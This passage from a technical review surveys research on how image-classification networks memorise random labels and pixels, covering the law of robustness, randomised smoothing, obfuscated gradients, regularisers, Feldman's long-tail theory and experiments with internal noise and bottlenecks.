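Rearranging the last condition gives the law. A smooth fit exists if the network has enough weights. Bubeck and Sellke construct one by placing a bump around each training example, whose height equals the example's label. The examples are far apart, so the bumps can be gentle, but storing their centres takes about nd numbers.

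For the 50,000 cropped images of Zhang and colleagues, d is 2,352 and nd is about 118 million. Their small Inception network has 1.65 million weights, so under the law its sensitivity must be at least about √71, or 8.4. About 100,000 weights are enough to fit the images, but fitting them with a sensitivity near 1 would take about 118 million.

These figures show how the quantities scale, but the constants in the theorem are far weaker. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, a 2026 paper that also covers functions with several outputs, proves the same rate multiplied by 1/512. That would reduce 8.4 to less than 0.02, and the logarithms would lower it further.

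The effect of cutting a network's capacity depends on how it is cut. Removing three quarters of the weights doubles the minimum sensitivity the network needs to fit the same noisy labels. Internal noise lowers the sensitivity without changing the number of weights. At sensitivity L, a network with p weights can fit only about pL²/d random examples. For 1.65 million weights, that is roughly 700 examples at L = 1 and 2,800 at L = 2. This would explain how noise can prevent a network from memorising images that are far apart.

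The law gives much weaker support to the hope that less memorisation means more robustness. It sets a minimum sensitivity for networks that fit noise but doesn't limit how sensitive other networks can be. The omitted factor also shrinks as label noise decreases, so the minimum is low for photographs with nearly correct labels. Bubeck and Sellke mention that one can avoid the law's conclusion by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, which resembles a capacity constraint.

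They themselves interpret the law as favouring larger networks. They cite several experiments in which increasing size improved resistance to adversarial images (images altered slightly to cause a mistake) far more than it improved ordinary accuracy. In a calculation they call highly speculative, they estimate that a robust ImageNet classifier needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of 2021 had 0.1 to 1 billion. The estimate relies on a guess at the effective dimension of photographs, which is much lower than the number of pixels.

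Later proofs have relaxed the law's conditions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) extends the law to other input distributions, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses networks whose weights can be any size, a case that Bubeck and Sellke had left open.

### Randomised smoothing and its guaranteed radius

Noise can also give a guarantee for an individual image. In randomised smoothing, one adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change to the image shorter than a certain radius can alter the outcome of this vote. If the winning class would receive a share p of the votes, with p above one half, the radius is at least

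R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is a probability and no longer a number of parameters, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a point must be for a share p of a Gaussian distribution to lie below it. With σ = 0.25 and 90% agreement, the radius is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. At 99% agreement it would be about 0.58.

The proof uses the worst possible classifier that still gives 90% agreement, which has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the image must be 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, so any shorter shift leaves more than half of the copies on that side.

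With pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.32 allows a change of about 82 brightness levels out of 255 in one value, or about 8 levels in each of 100 values. On a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 typically has a total length of about 97, roughly 300 times the radius.

Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet. They reported the share of images that the vote classified correctly with a guarantee at each radius, and its ordinary accuracy on unaltered images:

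| Noise σ | Ordinary accuracy | Radius | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

A larger radius needs more noise, which lowers ordinary accuracy. Nobody can calculate the exact share of votes for a neural network, so the method estimates it from many noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

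The guarantee doesn't carry over directly to a network with internal noise. It holds for any base classifier, including one with random units, but it relies on adding noise to the image and taking a vote. Noise in a hidden layer would give a radius measured in that layer's activations. If the layers below can magnify a change in the image fivefold, a radius of 0.32 in the activations protects against a change of only 0.064 in the pixels. A network that classifies each image once, with a single draw of noise, has no guarantee because it takes no vote.

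### How random units can hide a network's weakness

An attacker usually finds an adversarial image by following the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the network's error. In a network with random units, the gradient differs from one draw of noise to the next, so an attack that uses a single draw may fail. The network then looks resistant even though small changes to the image can still cause mistakes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls this an obfuscated gradient. The attacker can overcome it by averaging the gradient over many draws.

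Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. Their improved attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. One of the six, by Dhillon and colleagues, switched off hidden activations at random, a method closely related to internal noise. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. A network that Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial images kept 47% accuracy under the same limit.

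Bounded units may cause a similar problem without any randomness. The slope of a sigmoid is about 0.00005 when its total input is 10, so a network with many saturated units can have gradients too small for a gradient-based attack to use.

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs:

- Attacks that take one step succeed more often than attacks that take many.
- Attacks without access to the network's weights succeed more often than attacks with access.
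- Attacks fail on some images even with no limit on the size of the change.
- Random search finds adversarial images where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger permitted change doesn't make attacks more successful.

The checklist of signs of hidden gradients came with a caution that it might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that add noise inside the network and concluded that the checklist isn't a conclusive test. They attribute much of these defences' apparent robustness to hidden gradients. Claims that internal noise protects against adversarial images therefore need to be tested with attacks designed for randomised networks. Hidden gradients can't inflate accuracy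 on ordinary degraded images, because blurring an image or adding random noise to it doesn't use the network's gradients.

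## Training experiments: general regularisers on random data, and what suppressing memorisation costs

Neither theory settles whether a particular network will memorise random data, so researchers have tested this by training networks. The first experiments used ordinary regularisers, which at their usual strengths rarely stop a network from fitting random labels. Stronger settings and some less common methods can stop it, at least for as long as the experiments ran. On real images, suppressing memorisation sometimes helps and sometimes does harm, because some of what a network memorises is useful.

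### Weight decay, dropout and data augmentation

Zhang and colleagues tested three regularisers on random labels: weight decay, dropout and data augmentation. Dropout sets a random share of a layer's activations to zero at each training step, so the network can't depend on any single unit. Data augmentation alters each image anew in every epoch, for example by cropping or mirroring it, and keeps the label.

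On CIFAR-10 with the default weight decay, the small Inception network and the three-layer network fitted every random label, and the one-layer network fitted 99.21%. Only Alexnet failed to converge. Data augmentation did little to prevent memorisation either. Inception reached 99.93% on randomly cropped copies and 99.28% on copies with random mirroring and rotations of up to 25 degrees, though it needed more epochs and a decay factor (apparently for the learning rate after each epoch) of 0.999 instead of 0.95.

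On ImageNet, weight decay reduced the larger Inception network's accuracy on random labels from 95.20% to 87.81%, and adding dropout raised it to 91.18%. With the true labels, test accuracy was 59.80% without weight decay, dropout or augmentation, 67.18% with weight decay alone, and 77.84% with all three. These regularisers evidently improve generalisation without having to remove the network's ability to memorise.

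These tests mostly used one standard strength for each regulariser. AlexNet's failure suggests that the outcome depends on how strong the regulariser is for a given network, so each one needs to be tested at a range of strengths.

### Shared patterns before individual examples

Before testing regularisers, Arpit and colleagues studied the order in which networks learn. They randomised the labels of 20% to 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tracked accuracy on correctly labelled validation images. Accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. The network had therefore learned the patterns that images of a class share before it memorised the random labels.

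They also measured how complicated the learned function was by counting the validation images that lie close to a boundary between classes. An image counted if changing each pixel value by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 255, could alter the network's answer. They searched for such a change by following the network's gradient, adding some random noise to help escape places where the gradient is zero. Networks trained on random data had more of these images than networks trained on real data. In the partly randomised sets, the number rose sharply when the network moved from learning the real patterns to memorising the random labels. This agrees with the theory that memorisation requires an uneven function, which noise during training should discourage.

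Another result suggests that less capacity is not always better when data are noisy. When Arpit and colleagues replaced some of the MNIST training digits with random pixels, they needed a larger network to reach the best validation accuracy than they did with clean digits. They suggest that a larger network can fit the random examples without disturbing what it has learned from the real digits. On CIFAR-10 they saw the same trend for random pixels, but for random labels they found no relation between network size and validation accuracy.

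### A comparison over a range of strengths

To compare regularisers, Arpit and colleagues trained small AlexNet-style networks on CIFAR-10, using a separate network for each combination of setting and label type.

| Regulariser | Range of strengths |
|---|---|
| Dropout on hidden units | 0 to 0.9 of the activations |
| Dropout on the input | 0 to 0.9 of the input values |
| Gaussian noise on the input | standard deviation 0 to 5 |
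| Gaussian noise on hidden units | standard deviation 0 to 0.3 |
| Weight decay | coefficient 0 to 1 |
| Dropout with adversarial training | dropout 0.03 to 0.5, adversarial weighting 0.2 to 0.7 |

Arpit and colleagues plotted each regulariser's final training accuracy on random labels against the best validation accuracy it allowed on the true labels. A good regulariser produces a flat curve, because it can greatly reduce accuracy on random labels without changing accuracy on real data. Dropout did best, especially when the network also trained on adversarial images, but they do not say which regulariser came second.

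By this ranking, internal noise was less effective than dropout, although Tsvetkov and colleagues later got a much more favourable result for it. The choice of units may explain part of the difference. Arpit and colleagues used ReLU units, whose activations can grow large enough to make the noise insignificant, and they tested noise only up to a standard deviation of 0.3.

The findings of Arpit and colleagues are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues. Default dropout may leave memorisation almost unchanged while very strong dropout suppresses it. Arpit and colleagues also claim only that regularisers slow memorisation. A network that memorises more slowly still has less effective capacity, even if it would fit the random labels given more time.

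### Slower memorisation or none

*On information captured by neural networks* (2023) distinguishes slowing memorisation from preventing it, and puts dropout, weight decay and data augmentation among the methods that only slow it. In its account, preventing memorisation means limiting the information that the weights contain about the labels beyond what the images reveal. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the weights must contain at least about 37,000 bits about 50,000 random ten-class labels to classify half of them correctly. If training keeps the information below that amount, the network can't reach 50% accuracy on those labels, however long it trains.

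The paper illustrates this with MNIST digits, 80% of which are mislabelled. A network that learns only the true classes should therefore have a training accuracy of 20%. A method that explicitly limits label information achieved this, along with good accuracy on clean validation digits.

Ordinary regularisers can probably do more than slow memorisation. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with 10% noisy labels. This type of network divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. Strong enough weight decay pushed its training accuracy on the wrongly labelled images close to zero. The training schedule was fixed, so this doesn't prove that the network would never have fitted them.

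Such proof is hard to get, because memorisation can start very late. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) trained convolutional networks on random labels with much heavier augmentation than Zhang and colleagues had used. They applied random crops, colour changes, greyscale conversion and mirroring, and blended pairs of images along with their labels. The training loss hardly moved for about 3,000 epochs, then fell rapidly, and the network eventually fit the random labels of the original images perfectly. Anyone who stopped after 1,000 epochs would have concluded that augmentation prevents memorisation.

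These networks had also learned useful features. To test for this, Anagnostidis and colleagues removed the last layers and gave each test image the most common true label among the 20 training images with the most similar activations. For a ResNet18, a common convolutional network, the accuracies were:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 40.6% | 16.6% |
| Random labels | 12.4% | 5.0% |
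| Random labels with augmentation | 76.2% | 42.7% |
| True labels | 83.6% | 50.5% |
| True labels with augmentation | 91.3% | 68.2% |

On CIFAR-100, which has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, training on random labels without augmentation produced worse features than those of an untrained network. Adding augmentation made the features nearly as good as those learned from true labels without augmentation.

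The proposed explanation is that there are too many altered copies to memorise one at a time. Anagnostidis and colleagues tested this by giving every copy its own random label. The labels became harder to fit as the number of copies per image grew, until the network couldn't fit them within about 980,000 training steps. When all copies of an image share a label, the network has an easier solution. Its earlier layers learn to produce similar activations for all copies of an image, which requires features that survive cropping and colour changes, and its last layers attach the random labels.

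This works only if the copies resemble one another. One experiment replaced the altered copies of each of 1,000 images with 50 different photographs of the same true class, all with the same random label. Accuracy fell back to 12.41%, compared with 54.7% for ordinary augmentation of 1,000 images.

A network that fits random labels can therefore still have good features for real images.

### Changing the loss function

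A regulariser usually adds something to training. Patel and Sastry (2021), in *Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, changed only the loss, the function that measures how far the network's output is from the label. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy, −log g, where g is the probability the network assigns to the labelled class. It grows without limit as g approaches zero, so an image with a wrong label can have a very strong effect on the weights. Their alternative, the robust log loss, is

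log((α + 1)/α) − log(α + g) + the average of log(α + g′) over the other classes

where α is a positive constant and g′ is the probability assigned to another class. This loss has an upper limit. It is also symmetric, which means that for any output of the network, the losses for all the possible labels add up to the same constant C.

Suppose an experimenter changes each label with probability η to one of the other K − 1 classes. With a symmetric loss, the expected loss on the altered labels is

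Cη/(K − 1) + (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) × (expected loss on the true labels)

As long as the factor in front of the last term is positive, whichever of two networks is better on the true labels is also better on the altered ones. With ten classes, this holds for η below 0.9. At 0.9, the labels are completely random, the factor is zero, and every network has the same expected loss.

In the experiments, η was 0, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. With cross-entropy, networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST fitted nearly all the altered labels. With the robust log loss, training accuracy stayed well below its level on clean data, and when η was 0.2 or 0.4 the gap was roughly equal to the share of altered labels. These networks' predictions matched the original labels more often than the altered ones throughout training. Networks trained with squared error, another common loss, memorised the altered labels when the loss was in its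 usual form, but not when Patel and Sastry rescaled it to make it symmetric.

The theorem doesn't fully explain this. It concerns the average over all the labels that chance might have produced, whereas a network trains on one fixed set. For that set, perfect memorisation gives a robust log loss of zero, the lowest possible value. The resistance must therefore come from how training proceeds, probably because a bounded loss gives less influence to images that the network gets confidently wrong. Patel and Sastry trained for 100 or 200 epochs on a mix of right and wrong labels. They didn't try fully random labels, which would be a harder test.

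### Entropy bottlenecks on random labels

Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, did use fully random labels. His objective is a variant of the information bottleneck that penalises only the information about the image that the class doesn't account for:

minimise I(X;T|Y) − γ I(T;Y)

X is the image, T its compressed representation and Y the class. The first term is the number of bits that T contains about the image beyond those that identify its class. The constant γ is the weight given to predicting the class, so a smaller γ means stronger compression. At γ = 1, the aim is a representation with just enough information to identify the class, which is 3.3 bits for ten classes.

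Fischer trained networks on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, giving each picture a fixed random label. Every network compressed each picture into four numbers before classifying it. Ordinary networks began to memorise the labels after about 40 epochs. Networks trained with the new objective or the older variational information bottleneck learned nothing in 100 epochs if γ was below about 400.

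This is surprising, because memorised random labels can score as well on such an objective as ideally compressed photographs. The network probably never reaches the point of memorising them. Early in training, random labels offer no shared pattern to learn, so transmitting information improves the fit too little to offset the penalty, and the representation stays nearly empty. It is unknown whether this would change after 1,000 or 5,000 epochs, but Anagnostidis and colleagues saw sudden progress after 3,000 epochs, so later memorisation can't be ruled out.

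On real data the constraint did not seem to lower accuracy much. Fischer reports that both kinds of bottleneck improved test accuracy on Fashion MNIST, although the variational kind did noticeably worse at its γ = 1 setting. Compression beyond that point lowered accuracy considerably. On CIFAR-10, a very large network with the new objective reached 97.51% at γ = 1 and 97.06% at γ of about 150. The difference was larger on a newer set of test images, 93.6% against 91.9%. These CIFAR-10 results come from the best of three networks at each setting, chosen by test accuracy, and Fischer gives no result for the same network without a bottleneck.

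### Why rare examples may need memorising

A general argument suggests that suppression must cost something on real data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines how far a training procedure memorises the label of example i as

mem(i) = P(correct on i after training with i) − P(correct on i after training without i)

and suggests treating the label as memorised if the difference exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. For a network that fits ten-class random labels perfectly, the value is about 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for every image. For a typical photograph of a horse it is near zero, because the other horses are enough to classify it. Averaged over training sets and examples, it equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy.

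Feldman's argument for memorisation runs as follows:

1. Each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird seen from different angles. A few are common and a great many are rare, so the distribution has a long tail.
2. A network often can't classify members of a subpopulation until it has seen at least one.
3. A training set of n examples contains many subpopulations exactly once. Some of these single examples are outliers, so rare that nothing like them will appear again. Others belong to subpopulations with a frequency of around 1/n, which are likely to turn up in a test set of similar size.
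4. From a single example the network can't tell which case it is in. To get the useful ones right, it has to memorise the outliers as well.

The corresponding theorem is

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of single examples that the network fails to fit)

where τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once in the training set. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their kind, and τ is about 0.47/50,000. With ten classes, a network that guesses on those 8,500 examples gets about 7,650 wrong, which adds about 7 percentage points to a lowest possible error of 15%.

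The argument can also apply to wrong labels. If a mislabelled image is the only one of its kind, its label is still the network's best guess for similar images. If the image belongs to a common kind, the network can learn the right label from the others, and memorising the wrong one can do harm.

Feldman cites evidence from differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can affect the result and so prevents a network from memorising individual labels. Papernot and colleagues (2017) reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers with such training, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% without it. Accuracy fell much more on the more varied photographs, as the theory would suggest, though the method also adds noise that could reduce accuracy in other ways.

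Testing the theory directly requires measuring mem(i) for real images, and calculating it exactly takes a new training run for each image. According to Becker and colleagues, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead averaged over many runs, each leaving out a random 30% of the training set. This method still takes hundreds or thousands of runs. On CIFAR-100, the scores fell into two groups. Becker and colleagues cite this work as support for the view that memorising rare examples improves generalisation.

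Reviewers have been more cautious about how widely the theory applies. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how well such proofs apply to typical datasets. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation in machine learning, points out that networks probably memorise all the examples in the tail, but that some of these examples do not affect the prediction for any test image. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, arguing that memorised rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of features.

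The effect of a capacity constraint on accuracy depends on how much memorisation it prevents. In Feldman's example a network needs to memorise about 8,500 labels, whereas fitting random data means memorising all 50,000. A constraint could in principle allow the first but not the second, making random data unlearnable with little or no loss of accuracy on real images.

### Penalising a network for recognising its training images

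Becker and colleagues measured and suppressed memorisation while a network trained on correctly labelled images. They gave each training image a second, fixed label, chosen at random from 100,000 labels for ImageNet or 10,000 for CIFAR-100. An extra output layer, or head, is trained to predict this label from the network's last hidden layer. In the measuring version, this training changes only the head, so the rest of the network learns as usual.

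After ordinary training on ImageNet, the head predicted about 70% of the random labels. A head on the untrained network failed to fit the labels, so training had made the images easier to tell apart. In the trained network, accuracy was almost zero after the first layer and rose with depth. Later layers can't contain more information about an image than the first layer passed on, so the head's accuracy must measure how easily one layer can use that information. It also depends on the head's size, since smaller heads predicted fewer labels. The 70% result shows that the network's final activations distinguish individual training images well, but not that the network needed this ability to classify them.

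In the suppressing version, the network receives a penalty whenever the head succeeds:

penalty = −λ log(1 − q)

where q is the probability the head assigns to the correct random label and λ sets the strength. (Becker and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, which would reward success.) The penalty changes the network but not the head, so the two work against each other. The head tries to identify each image, and the network learns activations that make this difficult.

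With the best setting, λ = 10,000, the vision transformer's test accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%, while its training accuracy fell. Using ten heads with different random labels raised test accuracy to 69.2%. When the experimenters reshuffled the random labels in every epoch, so that no head could learn them, the gain disappeared. They also trained a new head on the finished network to check whether it still contained information about the random labels that the old head couldn't use. The new head predicted 14.65% of the random labels correctly, far fewer than 70% but far more than chance.

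On CIFAR-100, the same method lowered the test accuracy of a WideResNet, a convolutional network with unusually many channels per layer, even at small values of λ. Its training accuracy stayed the same.

### How well undersampling explains the difference

Becker and colleagues attribute the opposite results to the number of training images. If a class has many images, the features they share are likely to define the class, so forcing the network to rely on those features helps. If it has too few, the images may share features by accident, and a new image may then resemble one memorised example more than it resembles the shared features.

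Several of their experiments support this. When they trained the vision transformer on subsets of ImageNet, the penalty raised test accuracy only when the subset was a large part of the dataset. This is the most direct evidence, because the network and the kind of image stayed the same. They also trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, and its test accuracy fell just as the WideResNet's had, so the choice of network is unlikely to be the cause. On a version of ImageNet with very uneven class sizes, a network trained with a penalty of λ = 100,000 could not learn classes with fewer than about 80 training images. The effect on larger classes was mixed.

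Adding wrong labels to ImageNet made the penalty more beneficial, but this is weak evidence about undersampling, because memorising a wrong label usually does harm however many images there are.

The explanation fits CIFAR-100 less well. Its classes have 500 training images each, whereas the classes that failed on the uneven version of ImageNet had fewer than 80, though the two figures come from different images and penalties. Some CIFAR-100 test images are also known to be near-duplicates of training images, so memorising the training set raises the test score. The penalty did less harm on a corrected version without these duplicates, so part of the harm measured on CIFAR-100 is an artefact of the test set.

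The penalty partly moved memorisation to earlier layers instead of removing it. With the penalty on the last of the transformer's 12 layers, heads on layers 2 to 6 predicted more random labels than they did without it. When Becker and colleagues penalised all 12 layers, memorisation fell in every one, but the gain in test accuracy disappeared. They suggest that early layers need details of individual images even to learn general features. The improvement on ImageNet may therefore depend as much on where the penalty applies as on how much the network memorises.

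The link to Feldman's theory is also weaker than it first appears. Across the images of CIFAR-100, the head's success had a correlation of only 0.08 with Feldman and Zhang's scores. Becker and colleagues reply that those scores measure whether a network can generalise to an image from the others, so two near-identical images would both score low even if the network had memorised them. This criticism is fair, but it means that their experiments suppress something different from the memorisation in Feldman's theorem. The evidence supports a role for the number of training images on ImageNet but does not establish why it matters.

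Becker and colleagues also tested whether less memorisation makes a network more robust. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to the images, the ImageNet transformer classified 26.2% of test images correctly with the penalty and 25.1% without it. Under a standard adversarial attack that could change each pixel value by up to 1/255 of the full range, it classified 18.0% correctly with the penalty and 16.6% without it. These gains are no larger than the 1.5 points the penalty added on unaltered images, so they are little evidence of a separate benefit for robustness.

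## Training experiments: internal noise, a bottleneck and sigmoid units compared

In a 2017 comparison by Arpit and colleagues, internal noise reduced memorisation less than dropout did. Tsvetkov and colleagues came close to the opposite conclusion in 2020. In their experiments, internal noise was the only biological constraint that could by itself stop a network from learning random pixels, and it reduced accuracy on photographs only slightly.

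### Networks, data and settings

The experiments used adapted versions of two networks from Zhang and colleagues, the small Inception network and the much shallower AlexNet. Each network trained either on CIFAR-10 or on 50,000 images of random pixels, split equally among ten arbitrary classes. The experimenters matched the random pixels to CIFAR-10 separately for red, green and blue.

| Setting | Inception | AlexNet |
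|---|---|---|
| Channels in the first layer, normally | 96 | 200 |
| Channels in the first layer, with the bottleneck | 2 | 8 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Training lasted 100 epochs with batches of 128 images, or about 39,100 updates of the weights. Every combination of settings ran four times with different random seeds. For ReLU networks, the standard deviation σ of the internal noise went from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.05. For sigmoid networks it went from 0 to 0.2 in steps of 0.02, because a sigmoid's output can't exceed 1. (A figure caption calls these values variances. The software's noise setting is a standard deviation, according to Keras' *GaussianNoise layer*, so the caption is probably a slip.)

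Tsvetkov and colleagues made the bottleneck as narrow as they could without lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10. Because they chose the width this way, it is not a finding that the bottleneck alone did no harm on photographs. The bottleneck is also a mild constraint in AlexNet. It reduces the layer from its usual 200 channels to eight, which is still more than the three colour values that describe a pixel.

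### Experiment 1: noise alone is enough

Without internal noise, the networks fitted the random pixels perfectly even with a bottleneck, and replacing ReLU units with sigmoid units made no apparent difference. As the noise level σ rose, training accuracy on random pixels began to fall, reaching chance (10%) in the ReLU networks at a σ of about 0.6. Tsvetkov and colleagues plot these results for Inception and report that AlexNet behaved similarly.

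At noise levels that reduced accuracy on random pixels to chance, training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 showed what the researchers call only a minor drop. They were looking for this combination of chance accuracy on random pixels and good accuracy on photographs, and they conclude that ordinary networks have much more capacity than the task requires.

Adding the bottleneck to a noisy network lowered accuracy on random pixels further, but the bottleneck had no effect without noise. The experiments used a moderate noise level (σ = 0.2 for ReLU, 0.04 for sigmoid) and a high one (0.4 and 0.1). The extra effect was clearest at the moderate level, where noise alone had reduced accuracy less.

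### Where the bottleneck came from, and why it needs noise

Simulations in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex* (Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues, 2019) inspired the bottleneck. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to explain why cells in the retina and cells in the visual cortex respond to different things. Retinal cells respond in opposite ways to a spot and its surround, a pattern called centre-surround. A typical cell in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive the retina's signal, responds to an edge at a particular angle.

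Their network had two parts. The "retina" was a convolutional layer of 32 channels followed by a layer whose width they varied. The "brain" had up to four convolutional layers of 32 channels, followed by two ordinary layers. They trained each design on greyscale CIFAR-10 images for 20 epochs, from ten random starting points. To see what a channel responded to, they calculated how its activation would change if each pixel of a blank image became slightly brighter.

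When the retina's output layer had 32 channels, most of its filters responded to edges. When Lindsey and colleagues cut the layer to 4, 2 or 1 channels, its filters became centre-surround, and edge filters appeared in the next layer, where the network widened again. With two narrow layers in a row, both had centre-surround filters and edge filters appeared after them, so the widening seems to matter as much as the narrowing.

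Lindsey and colleagues also checked whether the number of units or the number of filter types was the cause, since cutting channels reduces both. In a version of the network where every unit had its own weights, limiting the number of units still produced centre-surround filters. These fell into two groups, one responding to light spots and one to dark, as in a real retina. When the researchers added noise to the images and penalised high activations instead of narrowing the layer, the filters continued to respond to edges.

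Tsvetkov and colleagues reasoned that filters for spots and edges should be bad for learning random pixels, which may require details of single pixels. Their results with the bottleneck alone don't support this, possibly because they narrowed the first layer, whereas Lindsey and colleagues narrowed the second. Tsvetkov and colleagues chose not to inspect the filters, so it isn't clear that their bottleneck changed them in the same way as Lindsey and colleagues' did.

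Lindsey and colleagues' other main finding, about depth, gives a better reason. When the "brain" had few layers, the narrow layer discarded part of the image and began to separate the classes. When the "brain" had many, the narrow layer passed on more of the image. In the deepest networks with a single channel, a linear function of the pixels accounted for about 90% of the variation in the narrow layer's output. An early bottleneck in front of a deep network therefore tends to transmit the image and leave classification to later layers. Such a bottleneck would do little to prevent memorisation in a deep network like Inception.

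This also suggests why the bottleneck helps once there is noise. If 96 channels carried the same signal, each with its own noise, the next layer could average them and reduce the noise by a factor of √96, or about 10. With two channels, the factor is only 1.4. A network can also average over neighbouring positions in the image, but this works much better for photographs, where neighbouring patches usually look alike, so averaging reduces the noise and keeps the signal. In random pixels, separate patches are unrelated, so averaging weakens the signal as fast as the noise.

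This would explain both the extra effect of the bottleneck and the greater damage to random pixels. The experiments did not measure how much averaging the networks did, so it remains a conjecture.

### Experiment 2: fewer classes and fewer images

Internal noise might cause the collapse on random pixels by interfering specifically with inputs that look like noise, rather than by reducing capacity. The network could then still memorise anything else. Tsvetkov and colleagues tested this with AlexNets at σ = 0.8, well above the level at which accuracy had reached chance. They reduced the number of classes from ten to as few as two, and the images per class from 1,000 to as few as 10.

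With internal noise, training accuracy on random pixels rose above chance when there were fewer images or classes, and it improved steadily as the training set shrank. This suggests that the noise limits how much a network can store, because a smaller set should not have helped if the noise made random pixels unlearnable as such. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also improved, though it was high throughout and had little room to change.

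The random labels in the test range from 20 bits, for two classes of 10 images each, to about 33,000 bits, for ten classes of 1,000 images each. The result also fits the law of robustness, under which a network of this size that computes a very smooth function can fit some hundreds of random examples but not tens of thousands.

Chance accuracy rises from 10% with ten classes to 50% with two, so a gain in accuracy that comes only from dropping classes may not be a real improvement. The effect of using fewer images per class is better evidence, because chance accuracy stays the same.

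The experiment rules out a complete block on noise-like inputs, but a partial block could give the same results. If averaging over positions helps with photographs but not with random pixels, noise will reduce the number of random-pixel images a network can learn by more than the number of randomly labelled photographs. The 2020 experiments used only random pixels. The direct test is to give real photographs random labels and train at σ = 0.6 or 0.8. If accuracy still fell to chance, the noise would have limited memorisation in general.

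Experiment 2 also doesn't distinguish a network that can't store more from one that needs more time. Arpit and colleagues found that networks without internal noise take more epochs to fit larger training sets, and that the increase is much steeper when the images are random pixels. So a noisy network that learns slowly would, like one that can't store more, do better on small sets than on large ones within a fixed number of epochs.

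### Why ReLU units did not outgrow the noise

In Experiment 1, the ReLU networks' activations did not outgrow the noise on random pixels, even though they were unbounded and in theory could have.

Batch normalisation is probably part of the reason. It rescales each unit's total input to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over a batch of images, then applies a learned scale and shift. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by ten doesn't change its activation, because the normalisation divides the factor out. The Inception network of Zhang and colleagues includes batch normalisation. If Tsvetkov and colleagues kept it when they adapted the network, increasing these weights, the easiest way to make activations large relative to the noise, would not have worked.

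It also makes the noise levels easier to interpret. Suppose a unit's total input is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, roughly as normalisation leaves it at the start of training. The activation of a ReLU unit then has a variance of about 0.34, and that of a sigmoid unit about 0.043. Dividing by the noise variance gives the signal-to-noise ratio, and the formula for channel capacity turns this into a limit on the information the unit passes on:

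| Units | Noise σ | Where it occurs | Signal variance ÷ noise variance | Most bits per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.2 | "moderate" level | 8.5 | 1.63 |
| ReLU | 0.3 | maximum in Arpit and colleagues | 3.8 | 1.13 |
| ReLU | 0.4 | "high" level | 2.1 | 0.82 |
| ReLU | 0.6 | random pixels reach chance | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| ReLU | 0.8 | Experiment 2 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Sigmoid | 0.04 | "moderate" level | 27 | 2.41 |
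| Sigmoid | 0.1 | "high" level | 4.3 | 1.21 |
| Sigmoid | 0.2 | maximum tested | 1.1 | 0.53 |

On this estimate, ReLU networks stopped learning random pixels at about the point where the noise became as strong as the signal. That may be a coincidence, since the calculation describes one unit early in training. But the calculation does show that the noise levels called moderate and high were not equivalent for the two kinds of network. A sigmoid unit at σ = 0.04 had much weaker noise relative to its signal than a ReLU unit at σ = 0.2, so it would be misleading to compare the bars for the two kinds of network at the same nominal level.

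Even with normalisation, the learned scale can grow, and a tenfold increase would raise the limit at σ = 0.6 from 0.48 bits to about 3.3. Perhaps training didn't find this solution because random pixels, unlike photographs, have no shared patterns to learn early on, so larger activations would have helped little at first. The same difficulty may have hindered Fischer's compressed networks on random labels.

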